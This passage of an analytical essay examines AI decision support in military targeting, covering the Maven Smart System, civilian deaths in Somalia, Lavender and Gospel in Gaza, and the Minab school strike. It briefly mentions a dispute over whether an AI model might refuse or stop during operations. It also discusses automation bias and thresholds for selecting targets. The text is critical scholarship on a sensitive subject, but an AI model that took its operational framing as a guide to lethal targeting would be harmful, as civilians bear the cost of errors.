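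Varona (2026) reported in October, in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Pentagon can keep excluding Claude unless the court changes the result.

Neither ruling settles whether current AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and removing a contractual limit doesn't make a model's targeting more accurate. Both sides are worried about reliability, one about a model stopping when it should act and the other about it failing to stop.

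### The case for letting machines into fast decisions

Human judgment is a poor safeguard when the human is exhausted, frightened and short of time. By one account, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct machine identification. A fair test therefore compares software with the people who would otherwise decide, in the time they would have, rather than with a calm analyst who has plenty of time.

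Delaying a strike to check the target can also lead to deaths. Suppose 95% of recommendations to strike a launcher are correct, a 10-minute check gives a real launcher a 20% chance to fire first, and each firing kills 20 people. Waiting then leads to 3.8 deaths on average. If each wrong strike would kill six civilians, even a perfect check prevents only 0.3 deaths on average. But if the launcher has no fuel and its chance of firing within 10 minutes is 1%, waiting leads to about 0.2 deaths, and the check is worth doing. The law doesn't reduce to this calculation, though what counts as feasible verification depends on the time available.

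Some defensive systems already work in seconds. A missile flying at 300 metres a second reaches a ship 50 seconds after the crew detects it 15 kilometres away, so navies let automatic guns fire at such missiles under human supervision. Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised defences of this kind for crewed ships and bases from its senior-level review. Success against missiles at sea is weak evidence that software can pick out a fighter in a crowded street, because the conditions are unusually favourable. The software mostly follows a fast object along a physical path, few civilian objects behave that way, and not firing may mean losing the ship. Even so, in 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American jet in Iraq, killing three airmen.

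Commanders say they have kept humans in charge while gaining speed. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026, as quoted by CSET, that humans will always make the final decision to shoot, while AI can do in seconds work that took hours or days. Both can be true, but a person's final decision is worth more if they have time to reach a different one.

Software can also lower the error rate but cause more wrong attacks, because it increases the total number of attacks. If 10 of 100 weekly attacks hit the wrong target without software, and 25 of 500 do with it, the error rate has halved but the number of wrong attacks has more than doubled. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the extra 400 attacks were necessary.

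Public evidence from real strikes is thin. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Project Maven reduced harm or improved accuracy in Somalia. In the two years before Maven's software arrived in December 2017, the monitoring group Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). In the next two years it recorded 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths, so the minimum number of deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. But President Trump had loosened the standard for strikes shortly before the software arrived by designating part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures are therefore evidence against a visible improvement in safety,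 but they don't establish that the software made strikes more dangerous.

### A checklist for using an output in a tactical decision

A commander could ask the questions below before letting an analytic output inform a decision to use force. They draw partly on safeguards that CSET and the ICRC recommend. If any answer is no, the commander can still use the output to decide where a drone or an analyst should look. A missile defence system that has to fire within seconds can't meet all of these conditions during an attack, so its commander has to set limits in advance on what it may fire at, where and for how long.

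1. Does the output describe something a person can check, such as a vehicle's type and position, and not a motive or a prediction of what someone will do?
2. Has the unit tested the software recently in this terrain and weather, with enough examples of this target and with decoys?
3. Can the operator see the original image or intercept, and confirm it with a source that fails for different reasons?
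4. At the expected number of recommendations, does each operator have as much time as the reviewers had in the test?
5. With that amount of time, do few enough errors remain for the harm that a wrong strike would do?
6. Is the information about civilians recent enough, and has a named person judged whether the target is lawful and the expected harm acceptable?
7. If the link fails or the model refuses a task, will the weapon stop safely, and can the unit continue by hand?
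8. Has the operator passed a test on this tool's weaknesses, and can the operator reject its output without having to justify the delay?
9. Does the unit record wrong outputs and wrong rejections, and does someone have the authority to switch the tool off when they increase?

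## Where analytic systems entered targeting anyway

American forces used analytic software in fast decisions long before outsiders could have checked it against such a list. In October 2019, special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Project Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat later told the American radio network NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

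If this account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle. But the detection didn't show whether the people inside were fighters or farm workers. The commander had to judge that at night, in the middle of a raid.

### How a score becomes a target

Suppose a detector scores vehicles from 0 to 100 by how closely they resemble a rocket launcher. An analyst estimating the size of a neighbouring country's arsenal can record a vehicle that scores 62 as doubtful. A targeting cell has to decide which vehicles to consider for attack, so somebody sets a threshold, and every vehicle above it becomes a candidate.

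The choice of threshold then depends partly on how many targets the commander wants. Suppose a threshold of 90 gives 300 vehicles, of which 270 are launchers. The commander asks for more, so the staff lower the threshold to 70, and the software gives 1,500 vehicles, of which 900 are launchers. Overall precision has fallen from 90% to 60%, and only about 53% of the 1,200 added vehicles are launchers.

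The list of candidates also becomes a queue, where each item stays until someone accepts or dismisses it, whereas nothing happens to an item on an analyst's list if nobody opens it. Probasco describes a digital path through the Maven Smart System, the American military's main targeting software. It runs from the analysts who review highlighted images to the people who choose targets, then to the firing units, and back to analysts who assess the damage. According to MeriTalk (2024), a general in the XVIII Airborne Corps told a conference that the corps' Scarlet Dragon exercise had at first used AI to identify potential targets and passed them digitally "to a shooter". Digital transfer prevents the mistakes staff sometimes make when copying coordinates by hand, but it also removes several chances for a person handling the file to notice something odd.

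Finally, review turns into approval, because an operator who opens a recommendation is given an answer and has to find a reason to refuse it, whereas an analyst who opens an image has to work out what the object is. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid rhythm, "Accept. Accept. Accept." The remark is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the officer approved anything wrong, because a run of correct recommendations would produce the same rhythm. Planting errors among the recommendations would test whether operators still catch them.

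In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that targeting software is a chain of algorithms whose flaws feed into one another. The process may also start with a human mistake. If a database wrongly lists a school as a barracks, the software can correctly locate the building, rank it and match it to a weapon, and still recommend attacking it.

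Systems like this may fall outside international rules on autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny reported that governments met at the United Nations in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty, but that the definition under discussion covers only systems that both select and strike a target.

### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 to help analysts who watched drone video. The special operators who first received it in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus. With a contractor's help they later found some uses for it, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. More than half of its detections were still wrong. That error rate is tolerable when a detection only tells an analyst where to look, because the analyst can glance at the spot and move on.

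At first, users saw the detections in the video programs they already had. In 2018 the project's leader, Colonel Drew Cukor, began working with the data company Palantir and others on a dedicated platform, and Palantir's version became the Maven Smart System. The XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020. That test did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), but by 2022 the system was central to the corps' targeting.

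During the war in Ukraine, the corps used Maven to find Russian forces and passed the Ukrainians "points of interest", each with a time, an elevation and a slightly imprecise location. According to Kraus, the name was meant to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. The corps sent 70 of these points on some days and 267 on the busiest. Ukraine could strike them much more easily once it had American rocket launchers with satellite-guided missiles. The Americans could therefore treat a point as intelligence while a Ukrainian battery treated it as a target.

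The best-known claim about Maven, that 20 people can match the 2,000-person targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, comes from Probasco's interviews and a visit to one exercise. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco later made the stronger claim that 20 people in 2022 did work that had required 2,000. Neither paper gives the number of targets, the share that were correct or the time spent on each.

The comparison is also uneven because the 2003 cell worked in a war, while the corps' exercises ended with live fire at practice targets. Much of the reduction in personnel may have little to do with AI. Probasco notes that without the system, the Army staff who coordinate artillery had no easy access to satellite data and did much of the process by hand. The claim is fairly good evidence that software can replace a lot of clerical work, but it provides almost no evidence about whether 20 people choose targets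 as carefully as 2,000.

Maven has since spread quickly. The director of the agency that ran it counted 20,000 active users in 2025. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. NATO bought its own version in 2025. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by the end of the fiscal year, which gives it a permanent place in budgets and planning. CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) links the order to the Pentagon's plan for joining up command and control across the services.

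Not all of these 100,000 users choose targets. Some headquarters use Maven to brief their generals, and its maps show friendly units as well as enemy ones. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). A single system saves a lot of searching and retyping, but separate databases sometimes disagree, and a disagreement can prompt an analyst to look again.

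### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters say better software should protect civilians. According to Kraus, one member of the Maven team argued that an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would not have killed ten Afghans if the military had received such software sooner. Maven played no part in that strike. The main public study to look for such a benefit is Shabibi's, published with Airwars, which compares Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after.

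| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from a rise in the number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The software may still have contributed to the rise in strikes, because finding more targets is one of Maven's purposes. Shabibi found no evidence of a benefit, which is a weaker claim than that AI caused the deaths.

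The obvious rival explanation is President Trump's March 2017 order loosening the strike rules. The order reportedly removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians (The Intercept, 2020). A retired general told Amnesty International UK that the order widened the possible targets to virtually any adult man seen near known fighters in a village sympathetic to al-Shabaab, the armed group the United States was fighting.

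The timing fits this explanation well. Amnesty counted 34 strikes in the last nine months of 2017 (3.8 a month), more than in the five years from 2012 to 2016. Most of those nine months passed before Maven arrived. In 2018, with Maven in the country, there were 47 strikes (3.9 a month). The pace jumped after the new rules and then hardly changed for a year. It rose again to 24 strikes in the first two months of 2019, and neither the order nor Maven's arrival explains why that happened so late.

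The looser rules could also explain the higher civilian death toll per strike. The "before" period includes about eight months under those rules. Suppose that 30 of its 64 strikes fell in those months and killed civilians at the later rate of 0.52 per strike, or about 15 people. The other 34 strikes would then have killed about 10, a rate of 0.28, and the looser rules would explain the whole pattern without any effect from Maven. The figure of 30 is a guess based on Amnesty's count, which may not match Airwars', so this calculation shows only that the explanation is possible.

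Airwars could test it by comparing deaths per strike after Maven arrived with deaths per strike in the preceding eight months, when the new rules were already in force. The comparison would still have problems, because the administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to use private contractors more. And if the operators did disconnect the software at first, its arrival date is a poor estimate of when it began to affect strikes.

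The death counts are uncertain too. The study's two minimums total 104, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a range of 91 to 167 for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only deaths with fair reporting or American confirmation. The study therefore seems to include cases with weaker evidence. American forces have confirmed only five deaths, which is very probably too few. In 2019, US Africa Command maintained that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had not killed a single civilian, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*.

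A Pentagon inquiry later contradicted that claim. According to The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023), the inquiry acknowledged that a strike in April 2018 had killed a woman and her four-year-old daughter. A task force had watched live video of their pickup truck and mistaken the two for one adult man. The strike came four months after Maven reached the country. Good detection software might prevent this kind of error, which also shows that the people the software is compared with make terrible mistakes.

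The Pentagon does not seem to have replied to the study. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no figures.

Better evidence on whether AI makes strikes safer would require the military to record which strikes used it, and it may not do so. According to Airwars, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in February 2024 that machine learning had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and elsewhere. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) looked into the case, Central Command said it "did not know" about the use of AI in those strikes.

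### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's army has used a system called Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures to attack, and another called Lavender to mark people. Most of the public detail about them comes from Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist who interviewed current and former intelligence personnel for +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2023 and 2024.

The army has been fairly open about Gospel's speed. Aviv Kochavi, its former chief of staff, said in 2023 that a targeting machine had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, where staff had previously produced about 50 a year. Later that year, the army wrote on its website that the system gives an analyst a recommendation, and that the goal is a complete match between the recommendation and the analyst's own identification. A complete match could mean either that the machine is always right or that the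 analyst always agrees with it, and only a test with known answers could distinguish the two.

Six intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender gave people in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked 37,000 people. One officer said the number changed constantly because it depended on where the army set the bar for counting someone as an operative.

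The officers alleged that early in the war that began in October 2023, the army approved the use of these lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand. The sample suggested that about 90% of the people marked were linked to Hamas. Reviewers then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. For junior operatives, the officers said, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths per strike.

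At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or five weeks of work for one person. A 10% error rate would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. Confirming that the target is a man would catch few of these errors, since it wouldn't show that a fighter has given his phone to his brother or that two men share a name.

The 10% figure may also be too low for the way the army used the system. It came from one sample at one threshold, and lowering that threshold would add people with weaker ratings. Nobody outside the army has seen the sample. The figure also measured whether a person had a link to Hamas, not whether the law allowed an attack on that person. But not every marked person became the target of a strike, so multiplying 37,000 by 10% estimates the number of wrong entries rather than wrongful deaths.

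The army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and check that it meets the requirements of international law and the army's own orders.

The dispute is partly about words, because a database that combines sources and rates people can do much of what the officers described. The more important disagreement is about practice, since the army described what analysts must do, while the officers described what they said people did under pressure. Records of when reviewers opened each file, what they looked at and how often they refused would largely settle the matter, but the army has not published any.

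Before the war, a book had already proposed a machine that would generate thousands of targets in wartime. *The Human-Machine Team* appeared in English in 2021 under the name "Brigadier General Y.S." The Guardian and Abraham identified the author as Yossi Sariel, then the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. Sariel described people as a "human bottleneck", both in finding new targets and in approving them.

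Software can reasonably be used to find targets faster. Approving them is slow because they have to be checked, so a system that removes the delay may also remove the safeguard.

The book's clues to militancy included belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, and frequently changing phones or addresses. Such clues lose their value in wartime, when the machine is meant to be used. If 90% of fighters and 80% of everyone else have had to leave their homes, a change of address multiplies the odds that someone is a fighter by only about 1.1. A model trained on peacetime data would give it far more weight.

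### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American officials, reporters and Palantir have described Maven's part in the war, but their accounts don't all support the same conclusions.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Harper. That is about 340 a day. The total doesn't show how many of the targets Maven proposed, or how long anyone spent on each.

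*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, cites a Washington Post report from March that Maven was generating and ranking targets. *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, from Zee News, cites a Bloomberg report that preparing a list of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts and that Maven helped condense much of this work into minutes. Both reports are compatible with Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance that people make the final decision to shoot, since software can propose and rank targets while a person approves them. The share of proposals that people rejected would be more informative, but it isn't public.

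On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The Trump administration first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts then identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have.

The Pentagon has not released its investigation. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that a related intelligence review was also late. Most of what is known about the cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation that drew on more than two dozen current and former officials. Several newspapers have repeated Bloomberg's account, but their reports do not independently confirm it.

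According to those officials, the site had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images showed that by about 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound. Images from the next year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An analyst noted some of the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the targeting database.

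Bloomberg also cited a New York Times report that targeting staff had relied on an image about seven years old, which did not show the school. This fits poorly with the other dates, because an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the football field. Perhaps the image was older than reported, or the people who looked at it did not recognise the school.

The table asks of each reported factor what would probably have happened without it.

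| Reported factor | Without it | Does it involve AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The targeting database listed the school as a military site | The school would probably not have been a target | No |
| The 2019 note was in a separate system | Somebody might have corrected the database | No |
| Staff relied on an old image | A current image would have shown signs of a school | No |
| No specialist in protecting civilians reviewed the site, after cuts to those teams | A specialist would probably have looked for schools nearby | No |
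| Staff had minutes for work that used to take hours | They would have had more time to check, but with the same database | Yes, in part |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence | They might have checked it themselves | Yes |

The four factors that don't involve AI could have led to the strike by themselves, as wrong records have in earlier wars. The order for an overwhelming first assault also left less time to prepare, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Without Maven, the staff might have struck fewer targets, or the same number with even less preparation.

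Some users' expectation that Maven would catch stale intelligence is the most direct link to AI, and it is a familiar kind of automation bias. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence showed its software to be at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. If the company is right about its responsibilities, these users were relying on Maven for a check that nobody had promised it would perform.

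Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the functions had already found some anomalies. This suggests that software could have helped prevent the strike, though an alert is useful only if the software has access to the correct information.

No public evidence shows that an AI system chose the school by itself. There is good evidence that the staff used Maven to prepare the attacks, but the claim that they relied on it too much comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may benefit from spreading the blame. The full report could settle more of this if it shows who or what first nominated the site, what Maven displayed about the age of the record, and whether anyone opened a newer image.

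A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. That conclusion doesn't depend on what software the staff used. The White House responded that the UN Human Rights Council, which the mission reports to, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

### Decision support for other military work

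In July 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco proposed using the same kind of software for military work beyond targeting. They think nearly any task where people combine large amounts of scattered data to make decisions could benefit. They examine two cases where they expect gains as large as those the XVIII Airborne Corps achieved.

A simpler case is supplying artillery with ammunition. Staff forecast what each unit will need, find out what it has, write an order and plan the delivery, much of it with spreadsheets, calls and messages. The units' stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and wrong. Maven already lists the planned targets, from which software could forecast demand. If it also had data on stocks and road conditions, it could keep a draft order up to date and plan deliveries much as parcel companies do, with a commander approving the result.

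This use of decision support meets the tests that apply to analysts' work. Someone can count the shells, check the route on a map and see within a day or so whether the delivery arrived. A truck that goes to the wrong battery can usually turn round. People may still die if the battery that needed the shells runs out during a fight, so units would need reserves and a way to order by hand.

The other case is the air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process that turns a commander's guidance into a day's flights. Staff agree on a list of targets, match each one to weapons, and then find aircraft, crews and tankers to deliver them. The list closes 36 hours before the flights begin, because one late addition can force changes throughout the plan. In 2003, one of the two researchers saw this delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq.

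Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would have software allocate the aircraft and write the detailed orders, which are long and rigidly formatted. They estimate that allocation could take a few hours, including human review, instead of 12 to 18 hours. They would have experienced people choose the weapon for each target, because they doubt software could do it reliably.

The main obstacle they see is getting data about the military's own forces. Suppose an attack needs four missiles of a certain type, and a squadron has two suitable aircraft and two available pilots. The software can't determine whether those pilots are qualified to fire the missile if that information exists only in the squadron's files. Units are often reluctant to share such records, sometimes because they worry outsiders will misread them.

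The proposal is less separate from targeting than its title suggests. The air tasking cycle includes drawing up the target list, and one reason for speeding up ammunition deliveries is that Maven lets artillery fire faster than it can be resupplied. Stanley had a similar worry that supply chains might not sustain the pace of the Iran campaign. Faster logistics could therefore increase how many targets someone has to check. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list pressure to cut time and staff, and less cross-checking, among the risks.

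They also give a strong argument for a shared system. Headquarters now keep separate copies of their target lists, so one may attack a place that another has already moved to the no-strike list. A single list would fix that fault. In Minab, however, according to the officials, the correction had never reached the main database, and a shared copy of that database would have spread the error to everyone.

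Neither of the proposed systems exists yet, so the expected savings are estimates based on analogies with Maven and parcel companies. The Army could start with ammunition, running the software alongside the existing staff in an exercise and counting late deliveries, wrong loads and hours of work for each. It could also cut the data links halfway through the exercise to see whether the staff can still get shells to the guns.
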